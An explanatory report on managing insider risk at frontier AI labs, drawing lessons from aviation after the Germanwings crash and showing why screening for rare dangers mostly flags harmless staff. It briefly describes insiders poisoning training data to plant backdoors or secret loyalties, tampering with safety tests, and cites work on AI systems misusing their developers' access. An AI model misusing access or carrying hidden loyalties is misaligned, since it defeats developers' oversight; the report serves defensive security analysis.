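# Can screening and support programs manage insider risk at frontier AI labs?

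## Insider risk at AI developers and the comparison with airline pilots

Insider risk is the chance that a person with authorized access to an organization's systems, premises or knowledge will cause serious harm, mainly by theft or sabotage. Intelligence agencies and nuclear plants have managed it for decades. Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now face it too, because some of their staff have access to things that a hostile government or a rival would want.

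A lab can respond to insider risk by giving fewer people access, logging activity more closely, and using hardware that blocks files from being copied out. It can also screen, vet and support its staff. Screening means examining everyone in a group to identify the few who may be dangerous or unwell. Vetting means checking a person's identity, history, finances and ties, before hiring or during employment. A peer support program is a confidential service in which trained colleagues help a worker with personal or health problems and refer serious cases onward. Commercial aviation has tried psychological assessment and peer support on a large workforce, most visibly in Europe after a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed an airliner in 2015.

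"Insider" here means any human staff member with access, including an honest engineer who does no harm. Some recent work, such as *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), extends the word to AI systems that misuse the access their developers give them. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) covers both humans and AI, but it defines a human insider more narrowly than most security teams do, as someone who has already betrayed trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways.

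### What an insider could do

The most straightforward act is to copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. To run the model, a thief would need only two other things, according to RAND (2024), a US research organization: computing power, which costs little compared with training the model, and the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. They also point out that a thief could remove the model's safeguards, so that it would help with cyberattacks it used to refuse to assist. Outsiders have to break in first, whereas the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that insiders start with valid credentials and knowledge of the developer's systems.

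Frontier model weights take up terabytes, which RAND expects to make unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent. Research secrets can be much smaller. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes techniques that an employee could pass on in a few sentences of conversation. Such techniques matter because they let developers achieve more with the same computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, the computation that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Stolen weights give the thief only one model, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A large state or a rival lab has these, but a lone criminal would probably have to find a buyer.

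An insider could also sabotage a lab's models without stealing anything. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists several possible targets: training data, training code, safety tests, and the AI systems that grade other models during training. Adding harmful examples to the training data, known as poisoning, can teach a model a hidden behavior triggered by a particular input (a backdoor) or a covert disposition to serve one person or group (a secret loyalty). *AI Integrity* (2026) ranks crude damage to a model's performance among the easiest attacks and a sophisticated secret loyalty among the hardest. If an insider tampered with safety tests, the lab would release a model mistakenly believing it had passed, and might then use that model to help build the next one. Delaney and colleagues warn that this kind of sabotage could compound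 over time and be difficult to detect.

Another insider risk at AI developers is direct misuse of the models. Staff often have access to a new model for weeks or months before the public does, sometimes in a "helpful-only" version without the usual safety filters. An employee could ask such a model for help with a weapon or a cyberattack without copying any files.

### Five kinds of insider

People do these things for different reasons, and a measure that works on one sort of person may do nothing about another. Five kinds are worth keeping apart:

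- The spy works for a state or a rival company, which either placed them in the job or recruited them once they had it.
- The thief takes weights or secrets for personal gain, whether that means cash, a better job or a company of their own.
- The employee acting from grievance or conviction wants to hurt the employer, or believes that the theft or sabotage is right.
- The coerced employee acts under threat, for example of blackmail or of harm to relatives.
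- The employee in crisis does harm during a mental health emergency, perhaps with no plan that outlasts it.

Most of this list comes from the AI security literature. RAND includes planted job candidates, bribery and extortion among the ways to get access to a model's weights. *AI Integrity* lists foreign intelligence recruits, ideologues and people with personal grievances, and rates insider threats as moderately likely. Neither list includes a mental health crisis, which we add because it is the case that worries people most in aviation.

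These categories can overlap. Debt can lead a would-be thief to work for a spy, and a grudge can make someone more willing to listen to a recruiter. The distinctions still matter because they determine what signs there are to notice, and when. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turned after joining their organization, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. If so, a background check at hiring usually examines a person who has not yet formed any harmful intent. But infiltration may be undercounted, because competent infiltrators are the insiders least likely to be detected. Martin and Mercer also judge that insiders can do the most harm when a capable outside actor, such as a hostile state, recruits and directs them. The most common insiders and the most damaging ones may therefore call for different defenses.

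The risks also differ by rank. Executives can often override security controls and explain away unusual access, according to *AI Integrity*, while junior researchers and engineers handle training pipelines directly and attract less attention. A screening program that reports to executives will have trouble examining them.

Staff who let secrets slip in casual conversation or at conferences are a large group that falls outside all five kinds, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count them as a major risk. These people mean no harm, so no test for bad intentions would find them, but training might help prevent the leaks.

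### How well protected AI developers are

The usual measure is a scale of five security levels that RAND drew up after interviewing 32 experts. Each level describes the attackers a system could probably withstand and gives a benchmark set of precautions. The right-hand column below lists precautions that concern people.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Examples of personnel measures added at this level |
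|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Basic security training for new staff |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Regular training for everyone; drills to find staff who ignore the rules |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | An insider threat program; a channel for reporting security risks |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | An advanced insider threat program; occasional integrity tests of employees |
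| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Personal protection for executives and staff who handle sensitive material |

SL2 does not address insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Protections against insiders begin at SL3 and are mostly technical. The measures RAND considers critical at SL3 are reducing the number of people who can access the weights, requiring those people to use software that makes the weights hard to copy, and building independent layers of defense. Some of the experts thought weights could not be secure unless access fell to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

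*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay by one of Delaney's co-authors, puts frontier companies broadly at SL3, which should stop a disgruntled engineer acting alone. Yet Delaney and colleagues quote the February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said its security did not then cover "sophisticated insiders". The two judgments are compatible if "sophisticated" describes insiders with outside backing. An engineer backed by a foreign intelligence service can draw on some of its skills and money, and SL4 and SL5 are the levels meant to defend against state operations.

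There is little public evidence of model theft. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one case, arguably two, in which a leading model irreversibly leaked, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French developer Mistral in early 2024. Whether a leak counts as a theft depends partly on the definition. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists a different kind of lapse from spring 2026. In the most serious case, unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access meant for a contractor. This let them use the model, which is not the same as having a copy of it.

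Publicly known thefts are rare, but the lack of confirmed cases offers little reassurance because the true rate is unknown. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public, and a lab whose weights have been stolen has commercial reasons not to disclose it.

Personnel measures have so far drawn only moderate interest. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. Vetting adapted to sensitive AI work is on the resulting agenda, but it is not among the ten areas rated most important, which are mostly technical and government measures.

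### Why pilots, and where the comparison fails

An airliner in flight depends on one or two pilots behind a locked door, and a single pilot can destroy it within minutes. An AI lab has more people and more points of access, but it also has to give individuals the means to do enormous damage because the work cannot proceed otherwise. As with a crash, the damage is irreversible, because no one can recall model weights once they have been copied.

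Both dangers are also rare, which limits how useful any test can be. The base rate is the share of a group that has the trait being tested for, so one spy among 2,000 employees makes a base rate of 0.05 percent. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous people whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of harmless people whom it clears. Airlines and AI labs would both be testing at a very low base rate, so they would face the same arithmetical difficulty.

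Fear of losing their work can keep both pilots and AI researchers from disclosing problems. A pilot who admits to depression to an aeromedical examiner, the doctor who certifies pilots as fit to fly, may lose their certificate and their job. An AI researcher who tells a manager about gambling debts, a breakdown or a threatening call from abroad may lose access to the best work in a small field. The people a program most needs to hear from therefore have the strongest reasons to stay silent. AI labs can probably learn the most from aviation on this problem, since the industry has had to work out what makes frightened professionals speak up.

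The comparison is weakest on motive. Pilots who crash aircraft on purpose are rarely spies or thieves, and they generally expect to die. An intelligence service might well coach a spy, but not a suicidal pilot, to pass a psychological interview. A spy may also be cheerful, solvent and well liked, in which case a test for distress would find nothing. The threat of prison, however, may deter a thief who hopes to enjoy the money, while it means little to a pilot who does not intend to survive.

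Pilots also answer to a regulator, which licenses them, sets the medical standard and can ground them whichever airline they work for. AI researchers need no license. A lab decides alone, within employment and privacy law, whether an employee is unfit for sensitive work, and an employee it rules out can still apply to a competitor. The lab is also judging its own staff, including people who may have criticized it, so they have a reason for suspicion that pilots, who face an outside examiner, do not.

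Investigators can usually reconstruct a crash, so aviation has a fair idea of how often its safeguards fail. A lab may never learn that someone copied its weights or altered its training data, so it could run a useless screening program for years without finding out. But a lab has more ways to stop the act itself than an airline, which can do little to physically stop a pilot at the controls. A lab can require a second person's approval before anyone accesses the weights, and it can limit how fast data leaves a server. An intrusive test of character is therefore harder to justify at a lab that has not yet tightened its access controls.

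Aviation's record is therefore most relevant to employees in crisis. It is also somewhat relevant to employees who are coerced or aggrieved, to the extent that they would ask for help if doing so were safe. Nuclear and intelligence vetting is a closer precedent for dealing with spies and thieves.

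## Germanwings and other deliberate acts by pilots: what was known beforehand

On 24 March 2015 a Germanwings Airbus A320 took off from Barcelona for Düsseldorf with 144 passengers and six crew. Half an hour later the captain left the cockpit. Within thirty seconds the co-pilot, who was 27, had set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest setting available. He kept the door locked and did not respond to the knocking or to air traffic controllers. About ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing everyone aboard.

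The fullest account is the BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the final report of France's civil aviation safety investigators. They concluded that the co-pilot had planned the act and meant to kill himself. He may have rehearsed it that morning. On the earlier flight to Barcelona, when he was also alone in the cockpit, he selected an altitude of 100 feet several times while the aircraft was already descending on controllers' instructions. The selections did not change the flight path, and French controllers' screens did not yet display the altitude a pilot had selected.

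In the five weeks before the crash, the co-pilot consulted at least five doctors, one of whom suspected psychosis, but none of them told Germanwings.

### A first depression and a conditional certificate

In 2008, Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, accepted 384 of 6,530 applicants for pilot training, including the co-pilot, then 20. He passed the company's tests of reasoning, interpersonal skills and personality, and then the medical examination for a class 1 certificate, which every airline pilot needs. In August 2008, shortly before his flight training began, he became severely depressed. He had suicidal thoughts and made several pacts with his psychiatrist not to kill himself. In November he suspended his training.

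The safeguards worked at this stage. When Lubitz applied to renew his certificate in April 2009, he disclosed a stay in hospital, and Lufthansa's aeromedical center withheld the certificate. That July his psychiatrist wrote that he was "entirely healthy". A psychiatrist working for the center reviewed the letter, telephoned Lubitz's psychotherapist and recommended that Lubitz be allowed to fly. The center then issued a certificate with a waiver, under which the certificate would become invalid if his depression returned.

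Lufthansa's doctors were therefore the first who could have kept Lubitz out of the cockpit for good. They knew about his depression, but the people treating him had told them it was over. The BEA thought Lufthansa's doctors might have cleared him too soon to be sure his recovery was stable, since he had only just stopped taking antidepressants. German rules at the time let them decide without referring the case to the national aviation authority. A referral would have brought in an outside opinion, but it might not have changed the decision. In 2010 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, refused him a private pilot's medical certificate because of the depression, but granted it within three weeks, after reading his German doctors' letters.

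The waiver's more serious weakness was that it relied on someone noticing a relapse but required no checks by a psychiatrist and no more frequent examinations than other pilots had. Aeromedical examiners saw the co-pilot seven times between February 2010 and July 2014. They knew his history and judged his mental state from conversation and behavior, which was the accepted method, and none of them saw cause for concern. They may well have been right, and even a specialist might have found nothing that July, because the BEA dates the new illness to about December 2014.

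### The relapse

A doctor signed the co-pilot off work for a week on 24 November 2014. In December he complained of poor sleep and failing eyesight, and several eye specialists found no physical cause. On 17 February 2015 a physician diagnosed a psychosomatic disorder and an anxiety disorder, prescribed a sleeping pill and referred him to a psychotherapist and a psychiatrist. A week later his psychiatrist prescribed an antidepressant.

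On 10 March the physician who had made the February diagnosis suspected a psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, and referred the co-pilot for treatment in a psychiatric hospital. Two days later the physician signed him off work for 19 days, which included the day of the crash. On 16 March the psychiatrist prescribed further antidepressant and sleeping medication.

The co-pilot did not give that 19-day certificate to Germanwings, and he withheld at least two others. The airline's roster showed him off sick on 22–24 February and 16–22 March. He returned to work on 23 March. He flew on 35 days between the start of December and the crash.

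The BEA could not establish a firm diagnosis. Most of the experts it consulted thought the records were consistent with a psychotic depressive episode, but they did not rule out other illnesses or a personality disorder.

### What stopped the people who knew

The physician who suspected psychosis was probably the person best placed to intervene. Doctors in Germany who disclosed a patient's secrets risked up to a year in prison. The criminal code allowed disclosure if there was no other way to avert an imminent danger, but doctors had no guidelines on when a pilot's illness met that test. Canada, Israel and Norway oblige doctors to report in such cases. The BEA found that without clear definitions, doctors tend to stay silent until the threat is unmistakable, partly to keep their patients' trust and partly because they fear being sued or losing the right to practice.

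The co-pilot's doctors urged more treatment and wrote sick notes. Investigators inferred that the doctors probably assumed he would stay at home. His doctors and relatives used their right to refuse interviews, so outsiders don't know how much the doctors considered the danger or what his family had noticed.

Germanwings could have grounded the co-pilot without knowing his diagnosis if it had known that a doctor had declared him unfit for work until the end of March. But it was up to him to tell the airline. The German aviation authority had no better way of finding out, because its medical staff received examination reports with the pilots' names removed, and he had not seen an aeromedical examiner since falling ill.

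The co-pilot's colleagues had little evidence of a problem. Pilots may fly with the same partner only a few times, and none of those who flew with him in the months before the crash reported a concern. His instructors and examiners had rated his flying above standard. Germanwings pilots had access to peer support, but the BEA found no record that he used it.

That left the co-pilot himself, who was required by European rules to stop flying and consult an aeromedical examiner. He knew he was unwell, and in March he emailed his psychiatrist about extra medication he was taking. Mediapart's *Germanwings probe urges doctors inform mentally unstable pilots* reports that prosecutors found evidence that he had concealed his illness and researched methods of suicide. The BEA suggested that he kept silent because the illness had impaired his judgment, he feared the financial loss, and he stood to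 lose the career he had wanted.

Lubitz owed 60,000 euros toward his training and had borrowed about 41,000 of it. If he had become permanently unfit to fly, insurance arranged by Germanwings would have made a single payment of 58,799 euros, roughly the cost of the training, but would not have replaced his salary. Fuller benefits required ten years' service and a minimum age of 35. Most Lufthansa pilots bought extra cover, but in December 2014 he wrote in an email that the waiver on his medical certificate was making it hard for him to get any. Being open about his first depression had therefore increased what he stood to lose financially by admitting a second. When the investigators called for better protection against loss of income, Lufthansa replied, according to Mediapart, that it already insured young pilots against medical grounding, but that insurance provided only the single payment.

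The BEA concluded that neither the airline nor the authorities could have stopped the co-pilot that day, because nobody had informed them. Some of the victims' families rejected this. Robert Tansill Oliver, whose son died, said in HeraldNet's *Germanwings crash* that the investigators were making excuses for an airline that had known about the co-pilot's condition. Lufthansa's doctors knew about his depression of 2008–09, but there is no evidence that anyone at the company knew of the relapse. A stronger criticism is that nobody required him to see a psychiatrist regularly in the years between. Such visits might have helped, though he hid sick notes and could also have lied to a psychiatrist.

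European regulators later changed the rules on psychological assessment, peer support and leaving a pilot alone in the cockpit.

### Other pilots, with and without warning

The BEA searched accident databases back to 1980 and listed 12 earlier events in which a crew member deliberately endangered an aircraft, may have done so, or became mentally disturbed in flight. The amount of warning people had varied a good deal.

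On JetBlue Flight 191, from New York to Las Vegas in March 2012, the first signs came after takeoff. The captain talked incoherently about religion, turned off the radios and told the first officer that they were not going to Las Vegas. When he left for the lavatory, the first officer brought an off-duty JetBlue captain into the cockpit. The sick captain tried to get back in, passengers held him down, and the aircraft landed safely in Texas. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Task Force on Measures Following the Accident of Germanwings Flight 9525* credited the cockpit door's manual lock with keeping him out. The lock that shut out the Germanwings captain worked on the same principle.

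The crash of LAM Mozambique Flight 470 in November 2013 closely resembled Germanwings. The co-pilot went to the toilet, and the captain, now alone, repeatedly selected a lower altitude until the aircraft hit the ground in Namibia, killing 33 people. The cockpit recorder picked up knocking and calls from someone trying to get in. Namibian investigators also reported that the captain had recently been bereaved and had other family troubles. A manager could have known about these troubles without reason to think he was dangerous.

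In October 1999, an Air Botswana pilot whose license the authorities had revoked for medical reasons took an empty ATR-42 and crashed it at Gaborone airport, killing himself. Revoking his license had not kept him away from aircraft. An AI lab would make the same mistake if it took an employee off sensitive work but left the person's passwords active.

In October 2023 an off-duty Alaska Airlines pilot was riding in the spare cockpit seat of a Horizon Air flight from Everett, Washington, to San Francisco. He chatted with the crew, then said he was not okay and reached for the handles used to cut off fuel to the engines if they catch fire. The two pilots fought him off and landed in Portland. He told police that he had been depressed for months, had barely slept and had recently taken psychedelic mushrooms. He has since said that he thought he was dreaming, and that fear of losing his medical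 certificate had kept him from seeking treatment. That fear makes his case similar to Germanwings, though no one has established that he planned to crash.

On a British Airways flight in 1996, the first officer became frightened of the altitude, and the captain diverted to Lyon. No one was harmed. Interviews afterwards showed that the first officer had behaved this way before and had taken psychiatric medication without declaring it.

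The last two columns of the table are judgments drawn from these facts, not findings by investigators.

| Case | Signs before the flight | Who knew | Would a test at hiring have shown them? | Could a colleague have noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germanwings, 2015 | Severe depression in 2008–09; anxiety, insomnia and possible psychosis from December 2014 | Lufthansa's doctors knew of the first illness, his private doctors of the second | No; he passed and then fell ill | Unlikely; those who flew with him reported nothing |
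| JetBlue, 2012 | None reported | Nobody, as far as is known | No | Yes, but only in flight |
| LAM Mozambique, 2013 | Bereavement and family troubles | Family, perhaps friends | No; the troubles came later | Perhaps the grief, but not the danger |
| Air Botswana, 1999 | A medical problem that cost him his license | The licensing authority | Unclear | Probably knew that he was grounded |
| Horizon Air, 2023 | Months of depression, lack of sleep, recent drug use | The pilot, probably people close to him | Unlikely | Perhaps a friend; the crew saw nothing until he acted |
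| British Airways, 1996 | An earlier episode of the same kind; undeclared medication | The pilot, perhaps earlier crews | Unclear | Probably, if the earlier episode was on a flight |

Hiring tests do badly at identifying these pilots because they take place years before the illness or crisis. Lufthansa tested the Germanwings co-pilot when he was 20. Schizophrenia, for example, typically begins in the mid-to-late twenties, and the BEA reports that doctors can seldom identify psychotic illness before the symptoms are obvious.

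Colleagues do somewhat better, but they can't always stop a problem they notice. In 1982 a Japan Airlines captain with schizophrenia pushed the control column forward with both hands just before landing. His co-pilot pulled back but could not raise the nose, and 24 people died. In 1994 a Royal Air Maroc captain deliberately flew into the ground, and the co-pilot, who was also in the cockpit, failed to prevent it.

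### Two crashes with unsettled causes

China Eastern Flight 5735 crashed in March 2022, killing all 132 people aboard. In its preliminary findings that April, China's aviation regulator reported nothing wrong with the crew's qualifications, the aircraft's maintenance or the weather, and gave no cause. On the first two anniversaries, it said the investigation was continuing. It did not attribute the crash to a pilot in any of these statements.

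Air India Flight 171 crashed seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad in June 2025, killing 260 people, some of them on the ground. The Week's *One year of Air India tragedy* (2026) reports investigators' preliminary findings that the fuel control switches had moved to "CUTOFF" and the engines had failed. The position of the switches does not show whether someone moved them on purpose, by mistake or not at all.

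In July 2026 the Indian government announced that tests had found nothing wrong with the locking mechanism of a fuel switch. Press accounts disagree about which aircraft the switch came from. IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026) says it came from the crashed aircraft, whereas The New Indian Express' *Govt says Boeing found no fault in Dreamliner fuel switch* (2026) links the test to a pilot's complaint on a different flight that February. If the second account is right, the result reveals little about Flight 171.

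India's government told the Supreme Court on 18 November 2026 that the final report on the Air India 171 crash needed another two to three weeks (James, 2026, *Air India 171 final report due in 2-3 weeks, court told*). India's investigators have asked the public not to speculate. Unless they find that a pilot acted deliberately, the crash should not be counted as a deliberate act.

### How rare deliberate crashes are

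*Psychiatry and Fitness to Fly After Germanwings* (Pinsky, Guina and colleagues, 2020) reviews the studies with the best published figures. In those studies, suicide accounted for between 0.33 and 1.42 percent of fatal aviation incidents. Most of the pilots involved were flying their own private aircraft and killed only themselves. Cases in which the pilot also killed others were rarer, with at least 18 incidents and more than 700 deaths.

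These figures are shares of fatal incidents, not the chance that any one airline pilot will crash on purpose. The BEA's list allows a rough estimate of that chance. Counting Germanwings, it contains seven airline crashes between 1980 and March 2015 that a pilot caused or may have caused deliberately, with 573 deaths. If the world's airlines averaged 20 million flights a year and employed 200,000 pilots over those 35 years, which are round numbers chosen only for scale, there was one such crash per 100 million flights, or one per million pilots per year. The true rate could easily be two or three times higher or lower, since some causes remain disputed and the databases may be incomplete.

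Aviation medicine's standard for rare events of this sort was developed for heart attacks. Many regulators accept a pilot whose medical condition carries up to a 1 percent chance per year of sudden incapacity. They accept this risk because a second pilot can take over, and the calculation assumes that the second pilot fails to do so at most once in 100 times. A pilot who wants to crash, or who has locked the other one out, removes that protection. The BEA therefore proposed a limit 100 times stricter, 0.01 percent per year, for mental disorders that might lead to a deliberate crash, though it acknowledged that this would be hard to achieve.

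It would also be hard to measure. On the rough estimate above, a pilot exactly at the limit of 0.01 percent, or one in 10,000, would be 100 times as likely as the average pilot to crash on purpose. That pilot would still have a 99.99 percent chance of not doing so in a given year.

### Hindsight and the missing comparison group

When a physician saw the Germanwings co-pilot on 10 March, the co-pilot was frightened, sleeping badly and possibly out of touch with reality. Doctors regularly see patients like this, and nearly all of those patients harm nobody, so the visit looks more like a warning after the crash than it would have before. Investigators would need to know how many other pilots showed the same signs and went on flying safely to judge how useful the signs were, and nobody has that count.

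Studies that the BEA cites found that about 10 percent of people report having had a period of depression at some point in their lives. At that rate, about 78 of the roughly 780 pilots at Germanwings would have had such a history. The real figure may be lower because medical checks exclude some applicants, but a rule that grounded everyone with a past depression would still have grounded dozens of harmless pilots to stop one.

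An Australian study, also described by the BEA, comes closest to a proper comparison. Australia has let some pilots fly on antidepressants since 1987. Researchers matched 481 certificate holders who were prescribed the drugs between 1993 and 2004 with a similar group who were not. Those prescribed antidepressants had 18 accidents and the comparison group had 15, a difference that could be due to chance. The study was too small to detect a change in something as rare as a deliberate crash, and it covered only pilots whose treatment the authorities knew about. It is still evidence against treating a depression diagnosis as a sign of danger in itself.

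In the studies that Pinsky and colleagues reviewed, 38 percent of pilots who killed themselves by crashing had an existing mental health condition, but 60 percent had told someone that they were thinking of suicide. The people around a pilot may therefore know more than the medical file records. However, most of these were private pilots, and the 60 percent figure comes only from pilots who died, so it can't be used to estimate how many pilots confide suicidal thoughts to a friend or spouse and never act on them.

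## Why screening for a rare danger mostly flags harmless people

Judging a warning sign requires counting both the harmless and the dangerous people who show it. The usual measure is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are dangerous. It depends partly on how good the test is, but mostly on how rare the danger is.

### The arithmetic at an example lab

The calculations from here on use an invented AI developer, the example lab. It has 2,000 staff with sensitive access, 200 of whom can reach model weights or change training code. Two of the 2,000 are dangerous, meaning they would steal or sabotage if they had the chance. The lab gives everyone a test that flags 80 percent of dangerous people (its sensitivity) and clears 95 percent of harmless ones (its specificity). All of these numbers are assumptions, and nobody knows how many dangerous people work at a real lab.

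The positive predictive value follows in three steps:

1. The test flags 80 percent of the two dangerous people, which is 1.6 people on average.
2. It also flags 5 percent of the 1,998 harmless people, which is about 100.
3. The total is about 101.5 people, and 1.6 divided by 101.5 is 1.6 percent.

The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity))

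At the example lab, an employee who fails a test that catches 80 percent of spies has about a 1 in 63 chance of being a spy. This chance is easy to confuse with the test's sensitivity, the 80 percent, so a manager who hears that an employee has failed may well conclude that the employee is probably a spy.

One way to reduce false alarms is to test the flagged people again. Suppose the lab has a second test that is just as accurate and fully independent, meaning that harmless people who failed the first test are no more likely to fail the second than other harmless people. The retest flags about 1.3 dangerous people and 5 harmless ones, so the positive predictive value rises to about 20 percent. But a dangerous person now has to pass only one of the two tests to avoid being flagged, and 36 percent of them will. A third such test would raise the positive predictive value to about 80 percent,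 but the three tests together would miss nearly half of the dangerous people.

The table varies the assumptions one or two at a time.

| Change to the basic example | Dangerous people flagged | Harmless people flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 100 | 1.6% |
| 20 dangerous people instead of 2 | 16 | 99 | 14% |
| Sensitivity of 95% | 1.9 | 100 | 1.9% |
| Specificity of 99% | 1.6 | 20 | 7% |
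| Specificity of 99%, but sensitivity of only 50% | 1.0 | 20 | 5% |
| Specificity of 99.9% | 1.6 | 2 | 44% |
| Independent retest of everyone flagged | 1.3 | 5 | 20% |

Better sensitivity hardly changes the share of flagged people who are harmless, because nearly all of them are harmless to begin with. Better specificity helps much more, but even when a test wrongly flags only one harmless person in 1,000, more than half of the people it flags are harmless.

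### The polygraph study

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applied this reasoning to spies. A polygraph records bodily responses such as heart rate, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. In the most common method, the examiner compares reactions to questions about the suspected offense with reactions to questions that almost everyone answers untruthfully or with some doubt. Liars should react more to the questions about the offense, but honest people who fear a false accusation may do so too.

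The committee measured accuracy with an index that can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen truth-teller. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The National Research Council reported a median of 0.86 in 52 sets of laboratory data and 0.89 in seven sets from real investigations, with the middle half of all results between 0.81 and 0.91. At settings that wrongly flagged about 10 percent of truthful people, the share of liars caught ranged from 43 to 100 percent across data sets.

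The committee thought that even these figures probably overstated accuracy in real investigations, and that accuracy in staff screening was almost certainly lower still. An investigator can ask whether someone took a particular file home yesterday, but a screening examiner has to ask whether they have ever improperly disclosed a secret, and an honest person may not be sure of the answer.

For its main illustration, the committee nevertheless assumed an index of 0.90 and a workforce of 10,000 that included ten spies. It compared a setting that flags people readily with one that flags very few.

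| Setting | Spies flagged | Spies missed | Loyal employees flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags readily, to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Flags few, to spare loyal employees | 2 | 8 | 39 | 5% |

The strict setting classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but passing all 10,000 without testing anybody would be correct 99.9 percent of the time. The overall percentage of correct results is therefore close to meaningless when the danger is rare.

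The example lab's imaginary test is much better than this polygraph, with an index of about 0.96 under the committee's statistical model. If the lab used the polygraph instead, set to catch 80 percent of spies, it would flag about 320 harmless people rather than 100.

Both examples use a base rate of one in 1,000, which may be too high. The National Research Council counted one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history. At that rate, the example lab's test would raise more than 6,000 false alarms for every dangerous person it flagged. The rate at an AI lab could be higher, though, because undetected spies are not in the count and foreign intelligence services might target an AI lab more intensively than they target most employers.

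Agencies that screen their staff seem to have set their tests to flag few people. The US Department of Defense reported that 290 of 8,784 people given counterintelligence polygraphs, about 3 percent, reacted significantly or disclosed something of substance. The committee inferred that most major spies would pass such a test. It thought that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Russia, would probably have escaped detection even if he had taken three such tests during his 15 years of spying.

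It concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen federal employees. The Department of Energy, whose nuclear weapons laboratories had prompted much of the debate, later cut its program from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Narrowing a program saves money and spares people suspicion, but it does not by itself make a failed test more informative. If the example lab tested only the 200 staff with the most access, and dangerous people were no more common among them than among other staff, it would raise about 10 false alarms instead of 100, but the positive predictive value would still be 1.6 percent. That value would rise to 14 percent only if both dangerous people were in the group, which is possible, since a spy would try to get into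 it.

Evidence about a particular event changes the odds far more. The committee gave the example of a polygraph with an index of 0.80, set to catch half of all liars. When half of the people tested are guilty, 81 percent of those who fail are guilty, compared with 0.4 percent when one in 1,000 is guilty. If the example lab's logs showed that one of 20 people copied a file last night, someone who failed the lab's test would have about a 46 percent chance of being that person, and the logs would have raised the odds more than the test did. Michigan Public's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (2025) describes federal agencies that turned to polygraphs in spring 2025. The fewer people who had seen the leaked material, the more likely it would be that someone who failed was the leaker.

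### What later research has added

Psychologists still disagree about how accurate polygraphs are. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, found that the quality of research had changed little since 2003 and that the committee's main conclusions still held. Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test*, were more favorable. They pooled 138 datasets and estimated a sensitivity of 87.9 percent and a specificity of 84.3 percent, but warned that these figures were suspect because the studies used different scoring rules. Handler worked for Converus, a company that sells lie-detection tests.

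Who is right makes little difference for screening. Even on the more favorable figures, the example lab would flag 1.8 dangerous people and about 314 harmless ones, a positive predictive value of 0.6 percent. Honts and colleagues left broad pre-employment screening out of their analysis, and they accept that spies and terrorists are likely to be very rare among people screened for national security jobs.

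New technology has the same problem. In *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues (2026) had 20 of 39 volunteers copy exam questions from a lecturer's email account, then tracked the eye movements of all 39 as they looked at pictures, some of which showed objects from the mock crime. Eye tracking classified 94.9 percent of the volunteers correctly. The polygraph classified 88.2 percent correctly, after the researchers excluded five recordings that the examiner found inconclusive. But about half the volunteers were guilty, while the example lab has only two dangerous staff members. If eye tracking were 94.9 percent accurate for both dangerous and harmless staff there, it would flag about 100 harmless people along with those two. The method also relies on details of a known crime that only the culprit would recognize,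 and routine screening does not begin with a known crime.

Predicting suicide is closer to the case of an employee in crisis. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies, reports sensitivities of 45 to 82 percent and specificities of 91 to 95 percent. The example lab's test is about as good as the best of these algorithms. The estimated positive predictive value was 0.1 percent in populations where suicide and self-harm are rare, and 17 percent where they are moderately common.

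### Why real tests do worse than the arithmetic

The calculations so far treat every dangerous person as equally likely to fail the test. A spy has more reason to cheat than a research volunteer, and may have professional help. The National Research Council noted that people can deliberately alter every bodily response a polygraph measures, and it was most concerned about serious adversaries with the resources to learn how. People can fake their answers to questionnaires and interviews in simpler ways, and this problem also affects the tests used on pilots. If coaching cut the sensitivity of the example lab's test from 80 to 40 percent, the lab would catch 0.8 dangerous people on average and still raise 100 false alarms.

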